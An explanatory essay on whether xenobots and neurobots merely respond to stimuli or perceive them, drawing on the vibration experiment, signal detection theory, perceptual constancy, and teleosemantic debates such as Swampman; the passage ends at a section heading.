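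The meaning of c changes in this kind of test because the experimenter chooses the cutoff. A lower cutoff produces more hits and more false alarms, so c falls even though the xenobot behaved the same way. The experimenter should choose the cutoff before seeing the data, or calculate the results for a range of cutoffs. Otherwise it is easy to pick the one that makes the effect look largest.

A low d′ is also harder to interpret when the subject hasn't been trained. A trained penguin that hears a tone has a reason to point to the target, but a xenobot that senses vibration has no reason to swim faster. It might change direction instead, or change only inside its cells. A test based on speed can therefore detect a xenobot's sensitivity to vibration but can't rule it out.

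### The xenobot vibration experiment

Pai and colleagues tested vibration because a cluster of genes associated with sensing sound and mechanical stimuli was more active in basal xenobots than in frog embryos of the same age. The cluster includes the gene for stereocilin, a protein of the inner ear, and *GJB2*, whose loss causes deafness in humans and mice. Its genes were among 537 that were more active in the xenobots for reasons other than the xenobots' larger share of skin.

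The team tested whether xenobots respond to vibration by putting a dish on a loudspeaker and playing pure tones through it. In a preliminary survey, xenobots changed how they moved at frequencies between 50 and 300 hertz, most strongly at 300. The team chose 300 hertz for the main experiment and turned the amplifier down until they could see no movement in the liquid. They then filmed each subject for ten minutes each before, during and after the vibration, taking one frame every two seconds, and tracked its position with software.

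The main group was seven xenobots that were seven days old and able to swim. Before the vibration, they mostly swam in circles. During it, they swam in straighter lines or wide arcs, and their peak velocity rose. A rise that large would occur less than one time in a hundred if vibration made no difference. They went back to circling when the vibration stopped, which makes it unlikely that they were just speeding up as the session went on.

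The team also tested nine one-day-old xenobots, which are about the same size and mass as the older ones but cannot swim because they have not yet grown cilia. They stayed still throughout, which rules out the simplest mechanical explanation, that vibrating liquid carries any object of that size around the dish.

Some mechanical explanations remain possible. Vibration could change the flow of water around beating cilia, which the younger xenobots lack. It could also reduce friction between a xenobot and the bottom of the dish, which would speed up a swimming xenobot but would not move an object with no propulsion of its own.

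To test whether vibration affects frog cilia in general, the team vibrated five embryos of the same age as the swimming xenobots. Embryos at this stage glide with their cilia but also move with their muscles, so the team stopped the muscles with 0.05 per cent tricaine, an anaesthetic. The embryos kept gliding, and their movement did not change significantly during the vibration. If 300 hertz made all frog cilia beat faster, the embryos should have sped up too. However, a test of only five embryos could have missed a moderate effect, and embryos differ from xenobots in size and shape, which could alter any mechanical effect.

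The anaesthetised embryos might have failed to respond because the drug had blocked their senses. Ramlochansingh, Branoner and colleagues (2014), in *Efficacy of Tricaine Methanesulfonate (MS-222) as an Anesthetic Agent*, recorded from the nerves of *Xenopus* tadpoles while bathing them in tricaine at up to the concentration used on the embryos. The drug blocked both motor and sensory nerves, including those of the lateral line, which detects movement in water. Their tadpoles were older than Pai's embryos, but the result makes it risky to conclude that embryos can't sense vibration. It would be useful to give xenobots the same dose, because the comparison with embryos would be fairer if they still responded.

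Pai and colleagues conclude that xenobots respond to the vibration, and that neither the movement of the liquid nor a simple mechanical effect on the cilia explains the response. The evidence that xenobots respond is good for such a small experiment, but the evidence against a mechanical cause is weaker because neither control was a swimming xenobot.

Other cells also respond to sound. Scientific American reports that Masahiro Kumeta and colleagues at Kyoto University played audible tones to cultured mouse cells that would normally become muscle, and found more than 100 genes whose activity changed. Ambattu, Moroni and Yeo (2026), in *A universal membrane-centric mechanotransduction mechanism for vibrationally stimulated cells*, note that cells can respond even to ultrasound, at frequencies they would not normally meet in the body. The xenobots' response may therefore come from a general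 property of cells and have little to do with the hearing genes. The mouse cells did not show a change in how a whole body moves. Pai and colleagues point to a closer parallel in coral larvae, which, like xenobots, swim with cilia and have no neurons. The larvae move towards the sounds of a reef, but nobody knows how they detect them.

The experiment did not measure sensitivity. The main test used one frequency at one strength, so it can't give a threshold or a psychometric function. The team recorded the strength as a setting on the amplifier's dial, so another laboratory with a different speaker could not reproduce the stimulus. Liquid that looks still may also be moving by amounts too small to see. Rößler and colleagues, by contrast, measured the sound at the position of the penguin's head after every session. Because 300 hertz was at the top of the range in which Pai and colleagues reported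 responses, their survey does not show where sensitivity peaks.

A speaker contains a magnet and a coil, so playing a tone through it produces heat and a changing magnetic field as well as vibration. To separate the effects of heat and the magnetic field from those of vibration, an experimenter could run the speaker just below the dish without letting it touch. Someone who does not know when the vibration was on could also check the tracking. Pai and colleagues corrected tracking errors by hand, and they do not report blinding in their methods. Blinding matters more for peak velocity than for average speed, because a single misplaced point can create a false peak.

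To measure a threshold curve for xenobots, a researcher would need to test about five strengths of vibration, measured as the acceleration of the dish, at each of several frequencies, mixed at random with periods of no vibration. Time would be short because xenobots live for only nine or ten days without food, and Pai's did not mature until day seven. Even without rest between sessions, a researcher could run at most 48 half-hour sessions like those in the experiment on each xenobot per day. Shorter trials would help if the response begins quickly, and adding glucose to the water would lengthen the xenobots' lives. Pai and colleagues say they are already mapping how the response depends on frequency and strength.

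### Genes for vision in neurobots

In the vibration experiment, the team used gene activity to identify a possible stimulus and then tested it. Researchers have taken only the first step with neurobots. Fotowat and colleagues compared neurobots with ordinary biobots and with biobots implanted with cells that did not become neurons. The genes that were at least 16 times more active in the neurobots included a large group involved in vision. This group included genes for several opsins, the proteins with which animals detect light, and other genes that frogs normally use only in their eyes.

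Neurobots have active vision genes, but this does not show that they can see or even detect light. The team measured RNA, the copies of genes that cells use as instructions for making proteins, and cells do not make protein from all of their RNA. An opsin also has to sit in a cell's membrane and bind a light-absorbing molecule related to vitamin A. The cell then needs the other molecules that turn absorbed light into a signal, and the signal has to reach something that changes what the neurobot does. If any of these steps fails, the neurobot will not respond to light.

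The measurement cannot show whether any one cell has all the necessary parts. The team pooled 5 to 16 biobots in each sample to get enough RNA, so the opsins and the proteins they work with could have come from different cells or even different neurobots. Normal development could also explain why the genes are active. The retina grows out of the embryonic brain, and cells turning into neurons may switch on some eye genes without building anything that works like an eye.

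In *Toward autonomous self-organizing biological robots with a nervous system*, Boettner reports Levin as saying that the team still has to confirm the finding in proteins and map it to individual cells, and that testing behaviour in light is an important next step. In Tufts University's *Scientists Create Novel Organism With Primitive Nervous System*, Levin's answer to whether neurobots might respond to light begins "We don't know".

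A threshold curve, which shows the least light needed for a response at each wavelength, could connect the genes to behaviour. Each opsin absorbs some wavelengths better than others, and in dim light human sensitivity closely follows what the opsin in our rod cells absorbs. If neurobots detect light with a particular opsin, they should need the least light at the wavelengths it absorbs best. If they respond only because a lamp warms the water, their thresholds should depend on how much heat each wavelength delivers. Removing the opsin gene should abolish a response that depends on the opsin and leave a response to heat unchanged. Removing the stereocilin gene would similarly test whether xenobots use it to respond to vibration. Until someone does this, their response does not show that the hearing genes are involved.

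Inactive genes are not evidence of insensitivity either, because cells can respond to a stimulus without the specialised proteins of a sense organ. The mouse cells, for example, responded to sound without them.

### Sensitivity without perception

If a laboratory did all of this and obtained a smooth psychometric function for xenobots' responses to vibration, with a low threshold and a high d′, it would have shown beyond reasonable doubt that xenobots are sensitive to vibration, but they might still not perceive it.

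A photodiode is an electronic component that produces a current when light falls on it. Its current fluctuates a little even in the dark. An engineer could present faint flashes mixed with dark trials, treat any current above a set level as a response, and count the hits and false alarms. The photodiode would have a d′, a criterion and a threshold, and its d′ might well be higher than a person's. Connected to an amplifier whose output rises by the same amount each time the light doubles, it could also follow Weber's law. Signal detection theory allows for detectors like this. *Driver's Personality and Behavior for Boosting Automobile Security and Sensing Health Problems*, which applies the theory to drivers in Mexico City, describes the detector as "human or machine". The formulas would work as well for an AI model, or for the liquid in the xenobots' dish if someone measured its ripples with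 a laser.

The photodiode produces a current that depends only on the light reaching it, so its current would be higher for a black page in sunshine than for a white page in candlelight. It senses light but does not perceive the colour of the page.

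## What separates perceiving from a mechanical response?

The physiologist Jacques Loeb thought that much animal behaviour was as direct as a photodiode's response to light. Loeb (1918) wrote in *Forced Movements, Tropisms, and Animal Conduct* that an animal "is forced to go where carried by its legs", whereas people may say that a moth flying into a flame wants to reach the light.

### Tropisms and a machine that followed a lamp

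Loeb called these forced movements tropisms, a word botanists used for the way plants bend towards light. His theory starts from the symmetry of the body. Light causes chemical reactions in each eye, and nerves carry the effect to the muscles. If a lamp is on the animal's left, the reactions run faster in the left eye, so the muscles on the two sides pull unequally and the animal turns left. Once it faces the lamp, its eyes receive equal light, so its muscles pull equally and it moves straight ahead.

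The theory made measurable predictions. Light-seeking insects with one eye painted black should circle towards the open eye, and they did. A fly treated this way climbed a vertical stick in a spiral. Bradley Patten shone lights from both sides on blowfly larvae, which crawl away from light, and measured 2,500 of their trails. The more the lights differed in strength, the further the larvae veered towards the weaker one.

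Loeb thought the best proof that animals seek light mechanically would be a machine that behaved the same way, and the inventor John Hays Hammond Jr. and a colleague, B. F. Miessner, had built one. It was a box about three feet long on three wheels, with two lenses in front and two light-sensitive selenium cells. Light on either cell started the motor. Light on only one cell also turned the steering wheel, which brought the other cell into the light. The box could follow a torch around a room at about three feet a second. Loeb concluded that there was no more reason to attribute sensations to light-seeking lower animals than to the machine.

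The machine showed that a simple circuit is enough to follow a light, but because its designers had worked from Loeb's theory, it was not evidence that moths contain such a circuit.

The zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings had already collected observations that Loeb's theory explained badly. In *Behavior of the Lower Organisms*, Jennings (1906) reported that *Paramecium* and similar single-celled animals usually respond to a stimulus by turning towards a fixed side of their own body, wherever the stimulus is, rather than directly towards or away from it. They keep changing direction until the irritation stops. The exception was an electric current, which made the cilia on different parts of the body drive the animal in different directions at once. Jennings thought all behaviour would look this ineffective if Loeb's theory were generally true.

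Jennings also found that the same stimulus could have different effects. A hungry sea anemone of the genus *Aiptasia* swallowed pellets of paper, and often took in meat within 10 or 15 seconds. As it filled up, it dropped the paper but still took meat, then took meat slowly, and finally refused it. Before it refused meat entirely, it might reject one piece and swallow the next.

Loeb dismissed "trial and error" as an explanation that led to no exact measurements, and quoted a reply by the biologist Frank Bancroft about *Euglena*, a single-celled swimmer that always turns towards the same side of its body. Bancroft imagined a small crustacean that steers directly by light but swims in a spiral because it has lost the legs on its left side. It would always swerve left, but more sharply whenever its left eye faced the light, and would end up heading for the light as *Euglena* does. An apparent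 series of trials could therefore be a forced movement in a lopsided body.

This reply may work for *Euglena*, but it doesn't explain the anemone's changing appetite. Jennings did not think the appetite was beyond physics and chemistry, and wrote that even memory and reasoning consist objectively of physiological processes. Both scientists accepted that behaviour has a mechanism, but they disagreed about whether it was simple enough for the stimulus and the symmetry of the body to explain what an animal did.

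Jennings noted that people say an animal perceives something because they see it react, and that by this standard an amoeba perceives almost every kind of stimulus that humans do. The same standard would count a photodiode as perceiving light, and Jennings did not offer a way to separate perceiving from reacting.

### Tortoises and vehicles

Flexible behaviour does not separate perceiving from reacting either, because very simple machines can behave flexibly. In the late 1940s the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter built small three-wheeled robots known as tortoises. Each had a photocell that turned with the front wheel, a switch that closed when the shell hit something, and a control circuit with two vacuum tubes. Moderate light attracted a tortoise and bright light repelled it. When its battery ran low, bright light no longer repelled it, so it could enter a hutch containing a lamp and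 a charger. The same lamp therefore had opposite effects on charged and drained tortoises, much as meat did on full and hungry anemones.

Walter also fitted the front of the tortoise with a small lamp that went out whenever the photocell detected a light. When the tortoise faced a mirror, the lamp's reflection attracted it and switched the lamp off. With the reflection gone, the lamp came back on, and the tortoise jigged and flickered. Walter remarked that people might take such behaviour in an animal as evidence of self-awareness.

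In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroanatomist Valentino Braitenberg imagined even simpler machines. One has two light sensors in front and a motor-driven wheel on each side, and more light on a sensor makes the wheel it drives turn faster. If each sensor drives the wheel on its own side, the wheel nearer a lamp turns faster and steers the vehicle away. If the wires cross, the vehicle turns towards the lamp and accelerates into it. Braitenberg described the first vehicle as a coward and the second as an aggressor. He warned that it is much harder to work out a machine's wiring from its behaviour than to design the machine, and that observers tend to overestimate its complexity.

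Finding a system's circuit does not rule out perception, because every perceiver has a mechanism. In human eyes, too, light causes chemical reactions, and nerves carry the effects to muscles.

A better test is whether the direct physical or chemical effect of the proximal stimulus, which is what reaches the sensor, fully explains the response. If it does, the response is mechanical. The distal stimulus is the thing or property in the world that caused the proximal stimulus. The state of the battery changes how a tortoise responds to light, but the tortoise still responds only to the amount of light on its photocell. A dim lamp nearby and a bright lamp far away are different distal stimuli, but they can have exactly the same effect on it.

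### Burge's criterion

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), the philosopher Tyler Burge distinguishes perception from sensory registration, in which a state of the system varies with what reaches the sensor. A perception represents something in the surroundings, so it can be accurate or inaccurate. Burge holds that perceptual constancy is sufficient for perception and conjectures that it is also necessary. By constancy he means responding in the same way to the same property in the surroundings while the stimulation reaching the sensor changes. Cohen's *Perceptual Constancy* gives the textbook definition as stability of perceptual response.

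Frogs illustrate the difference. Experiments that Adams and Maher discuss in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception* showed that frogs usually ignore a large object so distant that it casts a small spot on the retina, but snap at a small object so close that it casts a large one. The size of the object is therefore a better predictor of the frog's behavior than the size of the spot. Researchers had previously thought that frogs snapped at prey because certain cells in the retina, nicknamed "bug detectors", responded to small, dark, moving spots.

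It is harder to track a distal property than it may appear. How light or dark a surface is depends on its reflectance, the proportion of light that it reflects. But the light that reaches the eye also depends on the illumination:

light reaching the sensor = reflectance × illumination

Suppose that a white page reflects 90 per cent of the light that falls on it and a black page 4 per cent, and that sunshine is 10,000 times as strong as candlelight.

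| | Candlelight (10 units) | Sunshine (100,000 units) |
|---|---|---|
| White page (90%) | 9 | 90,000 |
| Black page (4%) | 0.4 | 4,000 |

A black page in sunshine sends over 400 times as much light to the eye as a white page in candlelight. A reading of 9 units could come from a black page under 225 units of light or a white page in dimmer light, so the reading alone can't show which page is there. Burge calls this the underdetermination problem, in which the stimulation at the sensor fits many possible causes.

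A system can make progress by comparing surfaces. In either light, the white page sends 22.5 times as much light as the black one, because dividing one number by the other cancels out the illumination. But two greys could have the same ratio. *Burge's Defense of Perceptual Content*, by Ganson, Bronner and Kerr, describes a solution from Alan Gilchrist and colleagues, who proposed that human vision treats the brightest surface in view as white. If white reflects 90 per cent of the light, the other page must reflect 90 / 22.5, or 4 per cent, which is correct in both sunshine and candlelight.

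The rule fails when nothing in view is white. If the brightest surface reflects only 45 per cent, the rule assigns it 90 per cent and doubles the estimate for everything else. People make similar errors. A piece of black paper alone in the beam of a hidden spotlight can look white until someone puts a white piece beside it.

According to Burge, the visual system works in accordance with such rules, as the planets move in accordance with Kepler's laws, but neither it nor the perceiver consults them. The criterion therefore requires no reasoning or language, and an experimenter could look for constancy in a xenobot. But Burge also assumes that sensory systems have biological functions. A separate problem is what could set a standard of accuracy for a system without a selection history.

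### Is constancy the right mark?

Adams and Maher, drawing on the philosopher John Haugeland, argue that constancy is not sufficient for perception. They compare it with shivering, whose function is to indicate that the body's core temperature has dropped. Shivering can go wrong, because an animal may shiver without such a drop, yet Burge would not count it as perception. On his account, shivering differs from shape constancy because it indicates a condition of the body rather than the shape of something outside it. Adams and Maher see no reason why distance should matter. They also doubt that variation in the stimulation matters, since a sphere has the same outline from every angle and we perceive spheres as well as cubes.

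The sphere is a weak example, because its image still changes size with distance and a flat disc can produce the same outline. Adams and Maher have a stronger objection about errors. Constancy is usually incomplete. For example, the size of the image on the retina partly influences people's estimates of size. A constancy mechanism cannot correct itself when this happens. They compare it to an open window that someone says should be shut. The window fails to meet a standard only because a person holds it to one, and a person has to shut it. Adams and Maher argue that a state can be inaccurate in its own right only if it belongs to a system that can respond to its errors.

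Ganson and colleagues object that constancy may make no difference to what the animal does with the result. Suppose a frog always snaps when its size-constancy mechanism gives a certain output. It would keep snapping even if that output no longer indicated food. They contrast the frog with the philosopher Fred Dretske's example of a rat that follows white walls in a maze because it has found treats beside them. If the treats stopped, the rat would stop following white walls, so what the sight of a white wall indicates helps to explain its behaviour.

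Both objections would make perception depend on the ability to change in response to results. Burge replies to Dretske that learning of this kind presupposes perception, since the rat must be able to see the walls before it can learn about them. This reply is reasonable, and it also allows researchers to test for constancy in a system before they know whether it can learn.

Ganson and colleagues deny that constancy is necessary, too. When both eyes point at a nearby object, the angle between their lines of sight is enough to calculate its distance. For eyes 6 centimetres apart and an object straight ahead, the formula is:

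distance = 3 cm / tan(angle / 2)

When the eyes converge at an angle of 6 degrees, the object is about 57 centimetres away. The angle is enough to determine the distance, so vision doesn't have to rely on an assumption, although the method stops being useful beyond about six metres. Burge counts this as a constancy because a red circle and a blue square can look equally far away. Ganson and colleagues reply that if any stability counts as a constancy, then so does tasting the juniper in slightly diluted gin, and Burge's criterion would no longer exclude taste.

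A digital camera is a more direct challenge. Suppose a white wall under a reddish lamp gives readings of 200 for red, 150 for green and 100 for blue. A common method of automatic white balance assumes that the colours in a scene average to grey. If the picture averages 100, 75 and 50, the software multiplies red by 0.75 and blue by 1.5, and leaves green unchanged. The wall comes out at 150 for all three, which is neutral. In bluer light the multipliers would be different, but the wall would still look neutral. The method also produces its own illusions. A lawn that fills the frame does not average to grey, so the software removes some of its green. Scientists have used the same assumption to model human colour constancy.

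A defender of Burge could say that perception guides a whole individual in activities such as eating and finding its way, whereas a camera only makes pictures for people. But an engineer could put the camera's software in a robot that sorts coloured blocks, and the colours would then guide what the robot did. The defender could add that the robot has no needs of its own, which may be a good reason to deny that it perceives, but is a different reason from a lack of constancy. The camera example suggests that constancy is good evidence against a purely mechanical response, and that anyone who thinks perception requires more than constancy has to say what else it requires.

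### Senses other than vision

Coliva (2012), in *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity*, accepts Burge's general distinction but notes that most of the evidence comes from the psychology of vision. Burge holds that smell and taste have no constancies of their own and so are not perceptual. Coliva suggests salmon as a possible counterexample, because they follow a scent as it grows stronger and weaker and appear to treat it as the same scent throughout.

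Schwarz, in *Review of Tyler Burge*, objects that the constancy requirement is just a stipulation. The requirement excludes sensations of heat and pain, and even the vision of honeybees flying fast along a route, although biologists say those bees represent their surroundings. A sense of temperature can also misrepresent an object's temperature. For example, a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature because it draws heat from the hand faster.

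Biobots are more likely to respond to chemicals, touch or vibration than to form images, so a criterion that excluded those senses in advance would be of little use for them. Experiments can show whether a sense has constancies. For example, Kenta Asahina and colleagues found in 2009 that certain neurons help fruit-fly larvae recognise an odour across a range of concentrations.

### Five tests

Every response depends on the system's state and on what reaches its sensors, so no experiment can eliminate proximal stimulation from the explanation. But an experimenter can find out what the stimuli that produce the same response have in common. For a photodiode it is the amount of light, whereas for a system with lightness constancy it is the reflectance of the surface. Even then, the ratio of light between two patches may account for the response almost as well. The more kinds of change in the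 stimulus that leave a response the same, the less likely it is that one simple pattern at the sensors explains it.

To test for constancy, the experimenter varies the distal property and the conditions separately. A grey card that reflects 20 per cent of 450 units of light sends out 90 units, and so does a white card that reflects 90 per cent of 100 units. A photodiode facing one card at a time would respond to them identically. A system that tracks reflectance should respond to them differently, provided it can also see enough of the surroundings to judge the illumination. An index that goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik measures how complete the constancy is:

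constancy = (response − proximal prediction) / (distal prediction − proximal prediction)

Suppose someone moves a page with a reflectance of 90 per cent into light half as strong. A viewer who judged only by the light reaching the eye would match the page to a 45 per cent grey in the original light, and a viewer with perfect constancy would match it to 90 per cent. A viewer who chose 80 per cent would score (80 − 45) / (90 − 45), or 0.78.

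Predictable illusions are evidence of the rule behind a perceptual constancy. For example, if a system treats the brightest surface as white, removing the white surfaces from view should make the remaining ones seem lighter by a predictable amount.

Perceivers often have several cues to the same property, as when they both see and feel an object's size. If the cues are independent, the most precise estimate comes from weighting each in proportion to 1/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of its errors. If vision has a σ of 1 millimetre and touch a σ of 2, vision should get 80 per cent of the weight and touch 20. Marc Ernst and Martin Banks showed in 2002 that people judging the height of a ridge come close to following this rule, and rely more on touch when the experimenter degrades the image. This shift is hard to explain if each stimulus simply triggers its own response.

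Transfer between senses is stronger evidence, because the stimulation at the two sensors has so little in common. In 2020 Cwyn Solvi and colleagues trained bumblebees to tell cubes from spheres by touch in the dark, and the bees could then tell them apart by sight alone. Bees trained by sight could also tell them apart by touch. The common factor was the object's shape. However, the test requires a subject that can learn, so failing it may not indicate a lack of perception.

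Finally, the same stimulus may lead to different actions depending on the system's state, as meat did with Jennings's anemones. This test rules out a fixed reflex, but it is the weakest of the five because Walter's tortoise passes it.

### A thermostat, a camera, a bacterium and a xenobot

| Test | Thermostat | Camera with white balance | Bacterium | Xenobot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constancy | Fails | Passes in part | Mixed results | No known test |
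| Predictable illusions | None of this kind | Passes | Misled by a uniform rise | No known test |
| Combining cues to one property | One sensor | One sensor | Adds signals together | No known test |
| Transfer between senses | One sensor | One sensor | No known test | No known test |
| State-dependent action | Only if someone resets it | No action of its own | Passes, in a mutant | No known test |

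In a simple thermostat, a strip made of two metals bends as its temperature changes and switches the heating on or off. If a warm lamp is next to the thermostat, the heating will switch off while the room is still cold. We can explain this without an experiment, because the strip responds to its own temperature whatever the cause.

Engineers routinely test white balance by photographing colour charts under different lamps. Cameras show partial colour constancy and make the mistakes we would predict from their software. The sorting robot shows that using the output for a task would not change these results.

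The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims straight for a while, tumbles, and sets off in a new direction. It tumbles less often when the concentration of an attractant is rising. Milena Lazova and colleagues reported in 2011 that, within certain ranges, multiplying the background concentration and the changes in it by the same factor did not alter the size or timing of the signal inside the cells. This resembles lightness constancy because the response depends on a ratio rather than the absolute amount.

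But a bacterium may meet a rising concentration because it is swimming towards a source, or because the concentration is rising everywhere. In 1972 Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland suddenly mixed *Salmonella*, which swims in a similar way, into a stronger, uniform solution of attractant. The cells swam smoothly for a time, as if making progress towards a source, so they evidently did not separate their own movement from a change in their surroundings. A fruit fly faces a similar problem, because the scene sweeps across its eyes both when the fly turns and when the scene itself moves. Ganson and colleagues think it plausible that the fly's visual system uses the fly's own motor commands to tell the two apart.

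Two other experiments with *E. coli* bear on the remaining tests. In 1974 Julius Adler and Wung-Wai Tso gave the bacteria an attractant and a repellent together, and their movement depended on which was present in the more effective amount. The bacteria were adding up signals for and against, which is different from using two cues to estimate one property. In 1984 Mizuno and Imae studied mutants that lacked the receptor for serine. Warming normally made these mutants swim smoothly, but it made them tumble once they had adapted to the attractant aspartate. The same stimulus had opposite effects depending on the cell's state. Ganson and colleagues would still call this behaviour inflexible, because the cell would respond in the same way if the temperature came to indicate something else.

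No one appears to have published results from any of the five tests on xenobots. The vibration experiment showed only that xenobots respond to vibration. State-dependent action would be the easiest to test for, by comparing how xenobots with and without glucose respond to the same vibration.

A constancy test would take more work. The same movement of the dish should move the liquid around the xenobot by different amounts at different depths. The experimenter could measure the movement of both the dish and the liquid, and adjust the speaker until a deep dish and a shallow one produced the same local flow. If xenobots responded equally in the two dishes, and their response always followed the local flow, that proximal stimulus would be enough to explain the response. If the response followed the movement of the dish at every depth, that would be evidence of constancy.

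Even then, the movement of the dish might be the wrong property to test. The system has no evolutionary past from which to infer a better one, so an experimenter would have to try several, such as the source's strength, direction and distance. A failure with one would not rule out the others.

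## Can a system with no history of selection misperceive?

Suppose that xenobots swim faster whenever their dish vibrates, however deep the water, and so pass the constancy test. Then a xenobot speeds up in a still dish because a lamp has warmed the water. Some philosophers would say that it can't have mistaken heat for vibration, because nothing in its past made vibration the thing it was supposed to detect. On this view, if perceiving requires the ability to be wrong, the xenobot does not perceive.

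The argument has four premises:

1. Perceptual states can be accurate or inaccurate.
2. A state is inaccurate when it fails to do what it has the function of doing.
3. Such functions come from a history of selection.
4. The system has no such history.

Without a history of selection, the system's states have no functions, so none of them can be inaccurate. It follows that the system does not perceive. The argument depends on the system's past, so no test of its present behaviour could overturn the conclusion.

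### The frog and the pellet

A frog that snaps at a rolling pellet seems to have made a mistake, but it isn't obvious why this counts as one. On the simplest theory, a state in the frog's brain represents whatever causes it. Both flies and pellets cause the state, so it represents "fly or pellet" and the frog is right both times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes this as the problem of error, in which anything that might have been a mistake becomes one more thing the state correctly represents.

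Teleological theories, also known as teleosemantics, solve the problem with functions. On most of these theories, a trait's function is what selection favoured it for, so the heart's function is to pump blood, not to make the thumping sound it also makes. A thing can have a function it can't perform. A damaged pineal gland that no longer secretes the hormone melatonin still has the function of secreting it. Similarly, a state in the frog's brain can fail to indicate what it has the function of indicating.

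Philosophers disagree about whether a frog that snaps at a pellet misperceives it. Ruth Garrett Millikan argues that the frog's perceptual state represents frog food, because snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when there was food in front of them. The frog therefore misperceives the pellet. Karen Neander argues that the state represents something small, dark and moving. A frog's eyes can't detect nutrients, so selection can't have favoured a visual response to them. On her view, the frog sees the pellet accurately, even though it gets no food, but a frog with brain damage misperceives when it snaps at an experimenter's hand or its own leg.

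### Swampman

The best-known challenge to these theories comes from a story Donald Davidson told in 1987, in *Knowing One's Own Mind*. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It destroys his body and, by pure chance, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, goes home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson denied that it recognises anyone or means anything by the sounds it makes.

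Davidson argued that Swampman's word "house" has no meaning because Swampman never learned it around houses. This argument doesn't depend on evolution. In a footnote, Davidson adds that an object made by accident could think, and that Swampman "simply needs time" to acquire the right causal history. The story therefore supports a requirement for an individual past, which is much easier to meet than a requirement for ancestors.

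Other philosophers used the story to object to teleosemantics. They argued, as *What Really Lives in the Swamp?* summarises it, that such a creature would of course see, plan and wonder, so representing things can't depend on selection. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* describes an informal survey of philosophers who want a scientific account of the mind. In that survey, this objection was the most important reason for not adopting teleosemantics.

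Millikan replies in *On Swampkinds* (1996) that Swampman does not belong with humans in any kind that psychology could study. We can learn about people in general by studying a few of them because people inherit copies of their genes from shared ancestors and selection removes harmful changes. Swampman resembles Davidson for a different reason, which is that they have the same physical make-up, and resembles other people only because Davidson does. She also argues that Swampman's brain does not have the function of thinking. The brain could also be used to make soup, and without a history of selection, nothing makes thinking its function rather than making soup.

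Swampman is disposed to greet Davidson's wife, but he would also greet a lookalike, and would walk past the wife if she were well disguised. To count the last two as mistakes, we have to decide which circumstances are normal for recognising her. Millikan argues that present dispositions can't settle this, since greeting the lookalike is as much a disposition as greeting the wife. Similarly, if a xenobot speeds up in both vibrating and warm water, its present dispositions can't settle whether either response is a mistake.

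In reply, Fred Dretske imagined a storm in a junkyard that happens to assemble an exact copy of his old Toyota Tercel, except that the needle of the "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the amount of fuel. Nobody made the gauge to measure fuel, so there is nothing it has failed to do, even though our first reaction might be to call it broken. Dretske suggested that if we should give up that reaction, perhaps we should also give up our first reaction to Swampman.

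Neander similarly argued that we have learned to infer functions from the appearance of design, and that this habit misleads us in cases that never occur. Neander and Millikan also compared the mind with water. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but wasn't H₂O would not be water, whatever people said about it. Likewise, if a history of selection is part of what thought is, Swampman only seems to think.

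These replies weaken the objection but do not show that history matters. The comparison with water works only if thought has a historical nature, which is the point in dispute. Experience raises another problem, because many philosophers believe that what people feel depends only on their present physical state. If they are right, Swampman could have a sensation of red. It would then seem to Swampman that something was red, which looks like a state that represents. Dretske avoided the problem by denying that Swampman has any experience. In any case, few people have a strong intuition about what a ball of frog skin perceives, so it is better to examine the premises.

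### Functions from learning, design and survival

The claim that functions need natural selection is the weakest of the four. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, teleological theorists themselves rarely restrict functions to those that evolution produced.

Dretske thought that learning could give brain states functions. When a rat learns to follow white walls to treats, a state in its brain comes to control its movement because that state indicates white walls. Indicating white walls is then the state's function, even if the rat's ancestors never encountered one. If a trick of the light triggers the state when no white wall is there, the rat misperceives.

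Learning might also help settle what an error is about. Dretske discussed ocean bacteria that do badly in oxygen and contain tiny magnets, which line up with the Earth's magnetic field and guide them down into mud with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into oxygen-rich water, where they die. This is an error if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they still do.

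In 1986 Dretske proposed that only a creature that can keep learning new signs of the same thing avoids this ambiguity. Such a creature's state can't be about a fixed list of signs, because the list can always grow. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so every creature's list is eventually fixed. Dretske later dropped learning as a requirement for representation, but the ambiguity remains for any system with only one way of detecting a thing.

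Design is another source of functions. McIntyre, in *Naturalizing Phenomenology?*, notes that Dretske's account begins with instruments such as thermometers and speedometers. A speedometer that reads 50 in a parked car is wrong because its makers meant it to show speed. Design can therefore explain how an instrument can be wrong, but it can't explain where accuracy first came from, because the instrument's standard depends on its makers' thoughts.

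Organisational accounts derive functions from survival instead. Matteo Mossio and colleagues proposed in 2009 that a part has a function if it helps to maintain the organism that maintains it. The same idea can apply to behaviour. *E. coli* changes direction when a harmful chemical becomes more concentrated, which helps it survive to do so again. Paul Griffiths objects that some behaviour has an obvious function but shortens life. In several small Australian marsupials, males put so much effort into one mating season that they greatly increase their risk of dying. The objection shows that survival isn't the only source of functions, but it may still be one.

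Nicholas Shea's theory of task functions (2018) combines these sources. An outcome is a task function of a system if it meets two requirements. The system must produce the outcome robustly, which means in response to different inputs and under different conditions. In addition, either someone must have designed the system to produce the outcome, or the outcome must have contributed to natural selection, to learning from feedback or to the survival of the organism.

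Shea imagines an earthquake in a workshop that assembles a machine by chance. Wherever we put the machine on the bench, it rolls to the same spot. Then a knock alters a setting, and it rolls to a different spot. Nothing about the machine makes the old spot right and the new one wrong. Now suppose the setting drifts at random until the machine reaches a charger, and charging locks the setting in place. Reaching the charger has become the machine's task function, so if a knock sends it elsewhere, it fails to perform that function.

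Shea rejects the seemingly simpler option of counting whatever would benefit the system in future, because almost any outcome would benefit the system in some circumstances, and because a benefit that hasn't happened yet can't explain why the system behaves as it does now.

On Shea's theory, a system formed by chance starts without functions but can acquire them quickly. Shea restricts the theory to simple systems and to processes that a person is unaware of, and allows that a conscious Swampman might represent things from the start. For a biobot, the theory changes the argument's premise about functions to "such functions come from design or from a history in which outcomes mattered". Experiments can investigate whether a particular xenobot has such a history.

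### Is inaccuracy a failure of function?

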